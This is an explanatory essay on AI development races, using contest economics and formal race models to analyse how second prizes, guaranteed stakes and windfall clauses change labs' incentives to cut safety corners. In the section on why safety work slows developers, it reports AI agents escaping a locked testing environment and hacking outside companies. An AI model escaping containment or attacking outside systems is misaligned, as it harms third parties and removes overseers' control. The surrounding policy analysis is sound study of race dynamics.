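# Intermediate prizes in AI development races and their effect on safety corner-cutting

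## AI races, safety corner-cutting and the kinds of intermediate prize

In a race to develop artificial intelligence (AI), an intermediate prize is any payoff to a developer that comes near the frontier of the technology but does not finish first. Examples include a government contract for the second-best system and revenue from a model a few months behind the leader's. Such prizes change how much a developer loses by not finishing first, and so how much it will give up to win. It can, for example, cut safety work, meaning the testing, monitoring and research that keep a powerful system from doing serious harm.

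### What the developers are racing for

An AI race is a competition in which several developers try to reach some level of capability before their rivals, because getting there earlier brings a larger reward. Most of the developers are companies, known in the field as labs. Papers define the end of the race differently. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), an early formal model, teams compete to build the first true AI and can get ahead by skimping on safety. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), the race starts with an AI model that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human scientists in every domain.

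Arbel and Tokson (2026), two law professors writing mainly about the United States and China, argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that "race" is the wrong metaphor because AI has no finish line and leads don't last. For example, OpenAI released o1, its first "reasoning" model, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek had a model of the same type four months later. AI products also have few of the network effects that let a first mover keep its customers.

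This is a good argument against a very large first prize, but a weaker one against the existence of a race, which requires only that a head start improve a developer's prospects. In Gan's calibration, a lab one year ahead of two level rivals has a 55 percent chance of becoming the commercial leader, compared with one third if all three are level. If a head start had no effect on these odds, commercial leadership would be a lottery; with a large enough effect, it would be a winner-take-all contest, in which only first place pays. If Arbel and Tokson are right, the real market is closer to the lottery. But developers act on what they believe first place is worth, and Arbel and Tokson themselves worry that talk of a race can produce one.

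### Why safety work slows a developer down

A developer that ignores safety can build advanced AI faster and more easily than one that does not, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026). Recent events at OpenAI show some of the delays and computing power that safety can require. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment and kept its largest planned run on hold, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The same document reports that OpenAI's new monitoring uses roughly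 20 percent as much computing power as the model activity it covers. In September the company declined to release a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as Ray reported in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (2026).

So developers do sometimes accept delay. But the August measures came after a break-out, and until then OpenAI had monitored only the runs it judged riskiest, not every run in which a model could use tools. It is hard for outsiders to tell whether that was corner-cutting or a reasonable guess about where the danger lay, because corner-cutting mostly consists of leaving things undone.

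The trade-off is easiest to measure in computing power. A lab must divide its chips between serving customers, building stronger models and doing safety research, so using more for one leaves less for the others. Gan assumes a split of 45, 50 and 5 percent, respectively. Under that assumption, cutting the share for stronger models from 50 to 25 percent delays arrival from 18 months to about 22.

*Racing effort* is the resources a developer spends to arrive sooner, while *corner-cutting* is giving up safety work, testing or caution for the same purpose. A lab can do one without the other, for example by buying more chips and still running every test, or by skipping a month of tests without spending more money.

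A developer may cut corners even when a disaster would ruin it too, because it bears only part of the loss. If three labs are each worth 300 million dollars, a disaster at any one of them might destroy all three. Suppose one lab can skip a test, which adds one percentage point to the chance of such a disaster and brings the lab 5 million dollars of extra business. The lab's own expected loss is 3 million dollars, so it skips the test. The expected loss for the three labs together is 9 million dollars, not counting losses to people who don't own a lab. Gan uses the term "hazard externality" for the part of the danger that a lab does not take into account.

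People inside the labs describe their position in similar terms. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees signed a statement asking the US government to help build the tools to slow development if that becomes necessary, as Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories said that no lab could slow down alone under "intense competitive pressure". Axios called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by racing, whatever the others do, but all would do better if none raced. OpenAI had already allowed for this in its 2025 safety framework, writing that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Fortune (2025) reported that critics singled out this line.

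Fear of a shared disaster restrains developers somewhat. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses a race between two profit-maximizing firms in which a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. When the firms are equally capable, both pause if their capabilities are only a little beyond what is safe, but both race if they are further beyond it.

### Two opposed intuitions about second place

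One intuition is that rewarding the developers that do not win makes the race less intense. A lab that does well in second place has less to gain from skipping a test, and just as much to lose from a disaster. Gan's results fit this intuition. In the baseline, half of the industry's final value goes to the winner alone, and the rest goes to the labs regardless of rank. Cutting the winner's part to a quarter lowers the share of computing power that each lab puts into stronger models from 50 to about 8 percent, and the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 49 percent. The direction of these changes is of more interest than their size, because the scenario has a very high starting risk and Gan does not offer the figures as estimates.

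The opposite intuition is that a valuable second prize encourages more developers to compete. A company with no hope of winning may enter for the second prize, and a company already in the race can spend the prize money on chips. Any chance of partial success also raises the expected return on research, which gives developers a reason to invest more in it. A second prize also gives the labs in second and third place something to compete for, when they might otherwise have conceded first place and taken their time.

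Both intuitions are plausible, and both effects can occur at once. Which is larger depends a good deal on the kind of prize.

### Four kinds of intermediate prize

A *rank prize* pays for a relative position, such as second place in a soccer final. In AI, a defence ministry that does not want to depend on one supplier might buy from the two highest-scoring developers. The developer in third place would get nothing, however good its system was, so developers would also race for second place.

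A *threshold prize* pays every developer that reaches a stated level of capability. For example, a health ministry might promise a fixed sum to each company whose system reads scans as accurately as a panel of radiologists. One company's success doesn't reduce what another can win. If the offer has a closing date, companies still have a reason to hurry, but only enough to meet that date.

*Interim income* is money that developers earn from products while the race is still on. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), and customers pay for it while the company works on successors. Developers can spend this money on the race itself, unlike a prize at the end. In Gan's model, labs serve customers, but the revenue does not enter their payoffs, so the calming result above applies poorly to this kind of prize.

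A *guaranteed stake* is value that a developer keeps whatever its rank in the race, provided no catastrophe destroys it. For example, three labs could sign an agreement that gives each of them a tenth of the eventual winner's profits. A losing lab's remaining business, including its staff, data centers and customers, is also a guaranteed stake. The condition that no catastrophe occurs distinguishes this kind of prize from the others, because it gives a lab with a large stake a reason to want the whole industry to avoid a catastrophe.

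Real payments mix these kinds of prize. Customers tend to favor the best model they can afford, so a developer's income during the race depends partly on its rank. A contract open to any system that passes a test becomes a rank prize if the budget covers only two suppliers.

### Added and split prizes

It also matters where the money comes from. An *added prize* leaves the first prize unchanged, as when a government pays the runner-up out of taxes. A *split prize* comes out of the first prize, as when the labs agree to share the winner's profits, or a ministry divides a fixed budget between two suppliers. The two have different effects on the *prize spread*, the difference in value between finishing first and finishing in the next place down. Here is a second prize of 40 in a race with a first prize of 100:

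| | First place | Second place | Prize spread | Total paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner-take-all | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Added prize | 100 | 40 | 60 | 140 |
| Split prize | 60 | 40 | 20 | 100 |

The runner-up gets 40 whether the prize is split from first place or added, but splitting narrows the spread between first and second place twice as much because it also takes 40 from first place. Adding raises the total prize by 40, which matters if the concern is new entrants. A threshold prize of 40 that both developers collect on top of the original first prize leaves the spread at 100, because first place is then worth 140 and second place 40.

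### How economists model a contest

Economists have a standard tool for situations like this. A contest, in the definition of the textbook chapter *An Introduction to Contests*, is a scenario in which several agents compete for a prize or prizes by spending something costly, such as effort or money. Elections, lawsuits, wars and patent races all qualify. A *contest success function* is a formula that turns the efforts of all competitors into each one's chance of winning. (If the prize is divisible, like a market, the same formula can give each one's share.) In the simplest version, a contestant's chance is its own effort divided by total effort:

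$$p_i = \frac{x_i}{x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n}$$

A developer that spends 30 against a single rival's 10 wins with probability 30/40, or 75 percent. Its expected payoff is that probability times the value of the prize, minus what it spent. In the chapter's basic model, the loser gets nothing.

The usual way to predict how much each developer will spend is to find a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices, one per contestant, from which nobody gains by changing only its own choice. If two identical developers, A and B, compete for a prize of 100, one more unit of spending by A raises A's chance of winning by $x_B/(x_A+x_B)^2$. A stops adding spending when that gain, times 100, equals the one unit spent. If both spend the same amount $x$, the condition becomes $100/(4x) = 1$, so each spends $x = 25$.

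Each then wins half the time and nets 50 − 25 = 25 on average. If A raises its spending to 35 while B stays at 25, A wins more often but nets only about 23. If A drops to 15, it nets 22.5. Both would do much better if each spent 5 and netted 45, but that arrangement is unstable because a developer whose rival spends 5 does best by spending about 17, which nets it about 60.

In this example each developer bears the full burden of its own effort, whereas corner-cutting can also harm others. Suppose the "effort" consists of taking risks, and half of the expected damage from each developer's risks falls on the other developer. Each then counts a unit of damage as half a unit, so the condition becomes $100/(4x) = 1/2$ and $x$ doubles to 50. Together the two developers cause expected damage of 100, which equals the full value of the prize.

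### Reading the designers' advice in reverse

Most of the large literature on dividing prizes in a contest assumes an organizer who wants as much effort as possible, as a sports league or an employer might, so its advice will mislead if applied directly to AI races. The standard result is that an organizer with a fixed prize budget should give everything to the winner, as Liu and Treich explain in *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests* (2021). *Optimal Contest Design with Entry Restriction* (2025) explains that a consolation prize reduces effort by making the higher ranks less attractive. If all the prizes are equal, nobody makes any effort.

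That drawback is an advantage to somebody who wants AI developers to hurry less. An AI race is more like lobbying, where firms spend money to win a favor from the state and most of the spending is wasted. Liu and Treich note that in such cases the aim may be to minimize effort.

The advice has exceptions, so reversing it takes some care. Sisak (2009) surveyed the results in *Multiple-Prize Contests* and concluded that a first prize always encourages effort, while second and later prizes have ambiguous effects. *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests* proves that a single first prize draws out the most effort when the costs of effort are linear or concave, meaning that each further unit costs the same as the last or less. When costs are convex, so that each further unit costs more, several prizes may draw out more effort than one.

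Convex costs seem normal in AI. Gan assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace of progress, which would make going twice as fast cost four times as much. When costs are convex, a second prize could speed developers up.

Another exception depends on contestants' attitudes to risk. Liu and Treich find that a guaranteed payment to losers, taken out of the first prize, always lowers effort if contestants care only about average returns. It can raise effort if they dislike risk and are "prudent", which roughly means that they save more when their income is uncertain. The payment works as insurance, which may make a contestant more willing to invest in a race it will probably lose. That analysis also holds the number of contestants fixed, so it leaves out anyone who would enter because of the insurance.

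Equal prizes, which in theory stop all effort, would also stop work on medicines and safety, so the aim in AI is not simply to minimize effort.

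## How the prize spread sets the reward for speed

In the simple contest for a single prize of 100, two identical labs each spend 25, and the loser gets nothing. If the loser gets a second prize, each lab can count on at least that prize, so its effort only raises its chance of winning the difference between the two.

The contest models below include only one kind of effort, so they predict how hard labs race but not whether a lab races by buying chips or by skipping tests.

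### Two labs

Call the first prize $V_1$ and the second prize $V_2$. Lab A's expected payoff is

$$V_2 + \frac{x_A}{x_A+x_B}(V_1 - V_2) - x_A$$

The $V_2$ at the front is the same however much A spends, so it has no influence on A's decision. What remains is the original contest with a prize of $V_1 - V_2$, and each lab spends a quarter of that:

$$x = \frac{V_1 - V_2}{4}$$

Adding a second prize of 30 reduces the prize spread from 100 to 70, so each lab spends 17.5 instead of 25. If the 30 comes out of the first prize, the spread falls to 40 and each lab spends 10. This 70/30 split has the same total prize money as the single prize, but each lab nets 40 on average instead of 25 because the labs spend less on trying to beat each other.

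A threshold prize that both labs receive does not change the spread, so each lab still spends 25. The same is true of a guaranteed stake, as long as no catastrophe can destroy it.

The dependence on the spread isn't a quirk of this formula. Lazear and Rosen (1979), in *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, derived it for workers competing for promotion. In their model a worker's output is the worker's investment in skill plus a random amount of luck, and the higher output wins. Each worker invests up to the point where

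$$\text{marginal cost of investment} = (W_1 - W_2)\, g(0)$$

Here $W_1$ and $W_2$ are the winner's and loser's pay, and $g(0)$ measures how likely the two contestants are to be so close that a little more investment would change the result. The levels of the two prizes affect only whether anyone enters. Lazear and Rosen describe a vice-president whose salary triples on promotion to president. The president's salary gives everyone lower down a reason to work, even though the vice-president's skills did not triple that day.

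Luck weakens the incentive. If luck follows a normal distribution, doubling its standard deviation halves $g(0)$, so the same spread gives half the reward for an extra unit of investment. In the simple contest, a similar adjustment is to raise each lab's effort to a power $r$ before calculating its share. With $r = 1/2$, quadrupling effort only doubles a lab's weight in the draw, and the three efforts above halve, from 25, 17.5 and 10 to 12.5, 8.75 and 5. The second prize still cuts effort by the same proportion, but the cut is smaller in absolute terms. If the AI market is as close to a lottery as Arbel and Tokson's argument suggests, labs have little reason to hurry, with or without a second prize.

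### Three or more labs

With three labs, a second prize gives each lab a reason to avoid finishing third. The strength of that reason depends on how the second prize is awarded.

Clark and Riis (1996), in *A multi-winner nested rent-seeking contest*, propose a rule that works like a raffle. Each contestant holds tickets in proportion to its effort. One draw decides the first prize, the winner's tickets are taken out, and another draw from the remaining tickets decides the second. Contestants choose their effort only once, before the draws. Clark and Riis worked this out for identical prizes, and Schweinzer and Segev (2008), in *The optimal prize structure of symmetric Tullock contests*, extended it to unequal ones. With $n$ identical labs and two prizes, each lab's effort is

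$$x = \frac{1}{n}\left[V_1\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right) + V_2\left(1-\frac{1}{n}-\frac{1}{n-1}\right)\right]$$

The two brackets show how sensitive a lab's chance of each prize is to its own effort. If a lab raises its effort by 1 percent, its chance of coming first rises by $1 - 1/n$ percent. The extra effort has two opposing effects on its chance of coming second. The lab does better in the second draw, which raises that chance by $1 - 1/(n-1)$ percent, but it is also more likely to have won the first draw, which lowers it by $1/n$ percent. With two labs, the loser of the first draw wins the second regardless of its effort, so only the negative effect remains.

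Here is the effort of each lab for a first prize of 100 alone, for an added second prize of 30, and for a 70/30 split:

| Number of labs | 100 for first place only | Second prize of 30 added | Split 70/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 25 | 17.5 | 10 |
| Three | 22.2 | 23.9 | 17.2 |
| Four | 18.8 | 21.9 | 16.3 |

The added prize slows the labs when there are two of them but speeds them up when there are three or four. Total effort rises from 66.7 to 71.7 with three labs, and from 75 to 87.5, or 17 percent, with four. The split prize slows the labs in every row, but by less as their number grows.

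To see why the sign changes, it helps to rewrite the three-lab formula in terms of the gaps between places, with $V_3$ as the payment for coming last:

$$x = \frac{2}{9}(V_1 - V_2) + \frac{5}{18}(V_2 - V_3)$$

The added prize narrows the gap between first and second place by 30, which reduces each lab's effort by 6.7. It also creates a gap of 30 between second and third place, which increases effort by 8.3. The labs care less about winning and more about not coming last, and here the second effect is larger, so effort rises slightly.

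Suppose all three labs put in 20 units of effort and one raises its effort to 21. Its chance of coming first rises from 33.3 to 34.4 percent. Its chance of coming second barely changes, from 33.3 to 33.6 percent, because the extra effort moves it out of second place almost as often as into it. Its chance of coming last falls from 33.3 to 32.0 percent. The main effect of the extra effort is therefore a lower risk of finishing third, which has no value to the lab unless second place carries a prize.

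Somebody who wants to slow three labs down with prize money should therefore not give it all to the runner-up. A second prize of 30 raised effort to 23.9. Splitting the same 30 equally between the two losers closes the gap between second and third place again and brings effort down to 18.9. Giving each loser 30 brings it down further, to 15.6, but costs twice as much.

Tossing a coin between the two losers for the whole 30 has the same effect as giving each of them 15. Clark and Riis made this point to correct an earlier model by Berry, in which effort turned out to influence only the first prize, while the others went to the remaining contestants at random. A second prize slows labs down under Berry's rule, however many labs there are, but can speed them up under Clark and Riis's rule because they have to compete for it. A defence ministry that also buys from the second-highest scorer is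 using something like Clark and Riis's rule. If it chose its second supplier at random from all the qualified losers, it would be using Berry's.

Prizes far enough down the ranking reduce effort, even when labs compete for them. With four labs, a small prize for third place reduces effort slightly. In large contests, any prize for a place below about the top 63 percent also reduces effort, according to Schweinzer and Segev's approximation.

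The three-lab result also holds only if the third lab is strong enough to compete. *The Role of the Second Prize in All-Pay Auctions* (Cohen, Lagziel and colleagues, 2023) studies a contest in which the highest effort always wins and no player recovers its effort. In one example, two strong players value the prizes at 10 and 5, while a weak player values them at 4 and 2. The weak player stays out, and the strong players act as if they were the only two, choosing efforts at random between 0 and 5, their prize spread. This happens when the strong players' spread is at least as large as the weak player's value for the first prize and at least twice its value for the second.

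A market with two leading labs and a distant third may respond to a second prize as shown in the top row of the table. But a larger second prize may also lead the weak player to compete, and the top row would then no longer apply. For example, if the strong players' second prize rises from 5 to 7, the spread falls to 3, which is less than the weak player's value for first place.

### How strongly labs respond

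In the examples so far, each unit of effort costs the same as the last. If speed gets more expensive as a lab goes faster, labs respond less to the prize spread. We can represent this by letting effort $x$ cost $x^k/k$. With $k = 1$, cost is proportional to effort, as before. With $k = 2$, going twice as fast costs four times as much, which is what Gan assumes about computing power for AI research. With $k = 4$, it costs sixteen times as much.

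A lab now stops adding effort when the gain from one more unit equals a marginal cost of $x^{k-1}$. For two labs this gives

$$\frac{V_1-V_2}{4x} = x^{k-1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad x = \left(\frac{V_1-V_2}{4}\right)^{1/k}$$

The *effort elasticity* is the percentage change in effort when the prize spread changes by one percent. Here it equals $1/k$ for small changes. For large changes the power has to be worked out in full:

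| Change in prizes, two labs | $k$ = 1 | $k$ = 2 | $k$ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread halved | −50% | −29% | −16% |
| Second prize of 30 added to 100 | −30% | −16% | −9% |
| 100 split 70/30 | −60% | −37% | −20% |

If effort is the pace of research, halving the spread lengthens an 18-month project to about 25 months when $k$ = 2 and about 21 months when $k$ = 4. The labs' spending falls by half in both cases. The pace falls by less because the labs give up the last increment of speed, which was the most expensive.

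Schweinzer and Segev's results give the same rule for more labs, with the effort in the earlier table raised to the power $1/k$. For three labs, the 7.5 percent increase in effort from adding a second prize falls to 3.7 percent when $k$ = 2. Convex costs shrink both the good and the bad effects of a second prize in this contest, but don't reverse either.

The elasticity also depends on how speed affects the chance of winning. In the simple contest only the ratio of efforts matters, so when both labs slow down, an extra unit of effort has more influence on the result, which partly offsets the smaller prize. In Lazear and Rosen's model the absolute difference matters, so there is no such offset. With the same cost formula, the elasticity there is $1/(k-1)$, so when $k = 2$, halving the spread halves effort instead of cutting it by 29 percent as in the simple contest. Even a reliable estimate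 of $k$ would therefore leave considerable uncertainty about how far a smaller spread would slow AI labs.

### When splitting the first prize speeds labs up

In 1902 the English statistician Francis Galton asked how to divide 100 pounds of prize money between first and second place in a competition. He suggested a ratio of three to one. *The optimal allocation of prizes in contests* points out that this answer is somewhat arbitrary because Galton never said what the competition was for.

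Schweinzer and Segev prove that in a raffle contest between equal contestants, giving the whole prize to the winner maximizes effort. This holds for any number of contestants and any cost curve, provided the contest has a stable outcome in which everyone makes the same effort. There may be no such outcome if small differences in effort are too decisive. So convex costs alone are not enough to make a split prize speed labs up. Some further feature is needed, and economists have found several.

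*The optimal allocation of prizes in contests* can be applied to labs that each know their own ability but only the range of abilities their rivals might have. It assumes at least three contestants, and the one that makes the most effort always wins first prize. A larger first prize makes everyone try harder, especially the ablest. A larger second prize makes middling and weak contestants try harder, since second place is the best most of them can hope for, but the ablest try less hard, because they lose less by coming second.

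When effort costs are linear, the loss of effort among the ablest contestants always outweighs the gain among weaker ones, but it may not when costs are convex. The ablest contestants are then already working so fast that each further unit of effort is hard to add, so a weaker incentive reduces their effort fairly little. The weaker ones are going slowly and can easily speed up.

In the paper's example, there are three contestants, doubling speed quadruples the effort cost, and the least able contestant's costs are twice those of the most able. Splitting the prize about 63/37 produces the most effort. By the paper's formulas, the most able contestant works 25 percent less under this split than with a single prize, one of middling ability works 14 percent more, and one near the bottom works 87 percent more. Average effort rises by only about 4 percent. A single prize can still be best even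 when ability is private and costs are convex, and *Optimal contests with incomplete information and convex effort costs* (Zhang, 2024) derives the exact condition.

AI labs keep much of their research secret, so it is reasonable to assume that ability is private. If the rest of the model fits too, a split prize would slow the leader and speed up the labs behind it. That helps if the main danger comes from the most advanced system, but does harm if it comes from weaker labs hurrying to catch up.

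Adding a second prize has a similar effect in this model even when costs are linear rather than convex. With the same three contestants, adding a second prize of 30 to a first prize of 100 raises average effort by 21 percent but lowers the most able contestant's effort by 6 percent. As before, the second prize speeds up three labs on average, although it would slow both labs in a two-lab race.

*Turning Up the Heat* (Fang, Noe and Strack, 2020) found that making prizes more unequal always discourages effort when contestants have equal ability and convex costs. Schweinzer and Segev found the opposite, also for equal contestants. The results differ because luck matters in Schweinzer and Segev's raffle, where a lab that spends slightly less than its rival still has nearly an even chance of winning, whereas in Fang and colleagues' contest that lab would lose.

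If luck plays no part, no fixed level of effort is stable, because a rival could win by spending slightly more. Labs therefore make their effort unpredictable. Competition drives their expected net gain to zero, so if three labs compete for a total of 100, each bears costs of 33.3 on average, however the money is divided between first and second place. The division changes how widely effort varies. Suppose that effort $x$ costs $x^2/2$. With a single prize, efforts range from 0 to 14.1 and average 7.1. With two prizes of 50, they range from 0 to 10 and average 7.9. The labs spend the same amount in both cases, but with two prizes less of it goes to extreme efforts, so they go about 11 percent faster on average.

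This argument holds only if the last lab gets nothing. With two labs, any second prize goes to the last lab, so it narrows the only gap between prizes and slows both labs.

I doubt that AI development is close to this case.

In Gan's calibration, even a year's lead is far from decisive, so luck matters a lot. The result also depends on labs being unable to choose how risky their methods are. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2025) shows that when contestants can also choose how much risk to take, a single prize again produces the most effort.

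*Tournament Rewards and Heavy Tails* (Drugov and Ryvkin, 2018) uses Lazear and Rosen's model, with any number of equal contestants and convex costs, to examine what kind of luck makes shared prizes effective. When luck is "light-tailed", meaning that extreme results are very rare, a single prize draws out the most effort. The raffle contest is one such case. When luck follows a power law, so that very large strokes of luck are still rare but more likely, equal prizes for everyone except the last-place contestant draw out the most effort.

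The effect of a prize spread depends on how far apart contestants finish. Equal contestants make equal efforts, so luck decides the ranking, and a little more effort changes a contestant's place only if somebody is just ahead. When luck is light-tailed, the leaders finish fairly close together, so extra effort to win first place is worthwhile. When luck follows a power law, the winner is often so far ahead that no realistic extra effort would have closed the gap, while the contestants at the back are bunched together. Prizes then draw out more effort if they reward getting out of last place.

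One of Drugov and Ryvkin's examples is a power law in which half of all results are above 2, a tenth are above 10 and a hundredth are above 100. With three labs, two prizes of 50 give 1.5 times the reward for extra effort that a single prize of 100 gives. With ten labs, splitting the 100 into nine equal prizes gives five times the reward for extra effort that a single prize gives.

It is hard to say which kind of luck AI labs face. If progress comes mainly from more chips and steady improvements, luck is probably light-tailed. If it comes from a few ideas that put one lab far ahead, a power law may fit better. DeepSeek's four-month delay in matching OpenAI's first reasoning model is weak evidence for light-tailed luck, since a power law should produce some much longer leads. With four labs or fewer, a single prize is always best for speed if good and bad luck are equally likely and equally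 large, so splitting the prize could speed up so few labs only if their luck were lopsided.

The effect of dividing a prize of 100 equally between first and second place therefore varies a great deal. These figures are for three labs, when going twice as fast costs four times as much:

| Type of contest | Change in average effort |
|---|---|
| Equal labs, raffle | −21% |
| Private ability, highest effort wins | +4% |
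| Equal labs, highest effort wins | +11% |
| Equal labs, power-law luck as above | +50% |

With only two labs, the same division would remove the spread, and effort would fall to zero in all four contests. The argument that splitting the prize slows labs down is much more secure for two labs than for three.

A government that awards contracts by competition has some control over which row applies, because it decides how precisely to measure performance. A very precise test makes small differences in effort decisive. Letina, Liu and Netzer (2023) show that when the organizer can choose both the precision and the prizes, equal prizes for everyone except the last-place contestant can draw out as much effort as any other arrangement, even in a raffle-type contest. An agency that split its budget between two suppliers to calm a race could undo some of the benefit by ranking them with a very precise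 measure.

In *Performance-Maximizing Contests*, Olszewski and Siegel (2017) study contests with so many contestants that each can predict fairly well which prize a given performance will earn. Contestants may differ in ability, and may or may not know one another's abilities. If each further improvement in performance is harder than the last, a long series of gradually smaller prizes maximizes performance. If the first improvement takes almost no effort, nearly every contestant should get a prize.

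Raising a prize in the middle of such a series has two effects. Contestants just below that place compete harder for it, until the extra effort has used up the whole gain. Everyone above it eases off, because slightly less effort now earns a better prize than it used to. Raising the first prize makes nobody ease off, since nobody ranks above it, so with linear costs the money should go there. With convex costs, extra effort at the top becomes steadily more expensive, and at some point another pound raises effort more if it is added to a lower prize.

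Olszewski and Siegel have in mind contests like the US National Science Foundation's grant competitions, which draw more than 40,000 applications a year, or sales competitions among Cisco's more than 15,000 American partners. The frontier of AI has far fewer competitors, so the result is weak evidence about the leading labs. It may apply better to the many smaller companies that compete for research grants or investment, where many modest prizes could produce more total effort than one large prize.

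## Payoffs that a catastrophe would destroy

In the contests above, a payment that every lab receives regardless of rank does not affect effort, but it can if a catastrophe would wipe it out. Suppose a lab will lose to a careful rival unless it skips a safety test. Skipping the test wins the race but brings a 30 percent chance of a disaster that leaves everybody with nothing. If the winner gets 100 and the loser nothing, skipping the test is worth 70 on average and running it is worth nothing. Now suppose both labs also receive 300 if no disaster occurs. Skipping the test is then worth 70 percent of 400, or 280, and running it is worth 300. The prize spread is still 100, but the lab now does better by running the test.

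This is the strongest argument for intermediate prizes, and several models of AI races contain a version of it.

### What the loser keeps

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, teams choose how far to cut corners rather than how much to spend. Each team has a capability $c$ and takes precautions $s$, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, $c - s$, builds its AI first. That AI is safe with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability and safety are in the same units, so a capability lead of 0.1 is just enough to offset an extra 0.1 of safety.

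In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the winner of a safe race gets 1, each loser gets $1 - e$, and everyone gets 0 in a disaster. They call $e$ "enmity", meaning how much a team minds a rival's success, but the algebra is the same if $e$ is a sum of money. In that case, $e$ is the gap between the winner's and a loser's prizes as a fraction of the first prize, and $1 - e$ is the stake each loser is guaranteed if the race ends safely.

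Suppose all teams know one another's capabilities and the leader is ahead by $\Delta$. If the leader takes precautions $s$, the runner-up can overtake it by taking slightly less than $s - \Delta$. The runner-up then gets 1 with probability $s - \Delta$. If it stays behind, it gets $1 - e$ with probability $s$. Staying behind is at least as good when

$$(1-e)\,s \ge s - \Delta \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad s \le \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

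The leader takes as many precautions as it can without making it worthwhile for the runner-up to overtake, so its safety is $\Delta/e$, or 1 if that is smaller. Here is the result for a lead of 0.1:

| $e$ | Loser's payoff if the winner is safe | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0% |

In a race this close, giving the loser half the value of winning reduces the chance of disaster only slightly. The same payment reduces it much more when the leader is further ahead. With a lead of 0.4, lowering the spread $e$ from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of disaster from 60 to 20 percent. Disaster becomes impossible only when the spread is no larger than the lead.

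Armstrong and colleagues also derive the average risk when capabilities are random, under different assumptions about what the teams know. These are the chances of disaster that their formulas give for two teams whose capabilities are equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1:

| What each team knows | $e$ = 1 | $e$ = 0.5 | $e$ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 0% |
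| Its own capability only | 67% | 56% | 39% |
| Everybody's capability | 67% | 42% | 10% |

A smaller spread helps in every row, but it helps least when each team knows only its own capability. A team that knows it is weak can win only by taking few precautions, and it doesn't know whether its rival is weak too.

The stake can also go to the winner. If every team receives a further $b$ when there is no disaster, the same derivation gives a safety level of $(1+b)\Delta/e$. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.1, a stake of $b = 1$ doubles the leader's safety from 0.1 to 0.2. Halving $e$ would have the same effect, but the stake achieves it without changing the spread.

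### Sharing the winner's profits

Developers could create such a stake themselves by agreeing to share the gains. A windfall clause is a promise by AI developers to give away a large part of any extreme profits, such as those above 1 percent of world economic output. The original 2020 proposal was mainly about fairness. Bova, Müller and Harack added the clause to Armstrong and colleagues' model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) and found that it could also make the race safer.

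Under the clause the money goes to good causes, not to rivals, so its effect depends on how much the developers care about those causes. Suppose the winner gives away a fraction $\tau$ of its profits, and every developer values a donated dollar at $v$ times a dollar that the winner keeps for itself. The winner of a safe race then gets $1-\tau+\tau v$. The donations are worth the same to the losers, so the spread between winning and losing shrinks to $(1-\tau)e$. In proportion to what the winner gets, the spread is

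$$e' = e\,\frac{1-\tau}{1-\tau+\tau v}$$

and the leader's safety becomes $\Delta/e'$. With $e = 0.5$, a pledge of half the profits and $v = 0.6$, $e'$ is about 0.31, and a leader that is 0.1 ahead raises its safety from 0.2 to 0.32. If the developers put no value on the donations, $e'$ equals $e$ and the clause has no effect. It then shrinks what the winner and the losers would get by the same proportion, so a risk that was worth taking before is still worth taking.

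Developers may have good reason to sign a windfall clause. In one of Bova and colleagues' examples, with two firms and $e = 0.5$, each firm's expected payoff without a clause is about 0.58, because a firm may lose and the race may end in disaster. If both pledge their entire windfall, neither has a reason to cut corners, so disaster becomes impossible and each firm's payoff is $v$, the value it places on a donated dollar. Both therefore gain from the pledge if they value a donated dollar at about 58 cents or more.

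Even a known leader can gain from a clause. With $e = 0.5$ and $v = 0.6$ again, a leader that is 0.1 ahead takes precautions of 0.2 without a clause, so its expected payoff is 0.2. By Bova and colleagues' formula, the smallest pledge that makes the race completely safe is 87 percent of the profits. The leader then keeps 13 percent of the profits, plus donations that it values at 52 percent, and its payoff rises to 0.65.

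The obvious weakness is that the winner has to pay after the danger has passed, when it gains nothing by paying. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts. They show that firms rarely want to leave the clause once they learn who is ahead, but staying in at that point is easier than handing over the money after winning. If rivals expect the winner to break its promise, the clause does not improve safety.

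Paying rivals directly would be more effective per dollar. With $e = 1$ and a lead of 0.1, a winner that gives 30 percent of its profits to a single rival raises its safety from 0.1 to 0.175. Donating the same 30 percent raises it only to 0.143, even if both firms value donations as highly as their own profits. Like a split prize, the payment to a rival narrows the spread by both lowering the winner's payoff and raising the loser's.

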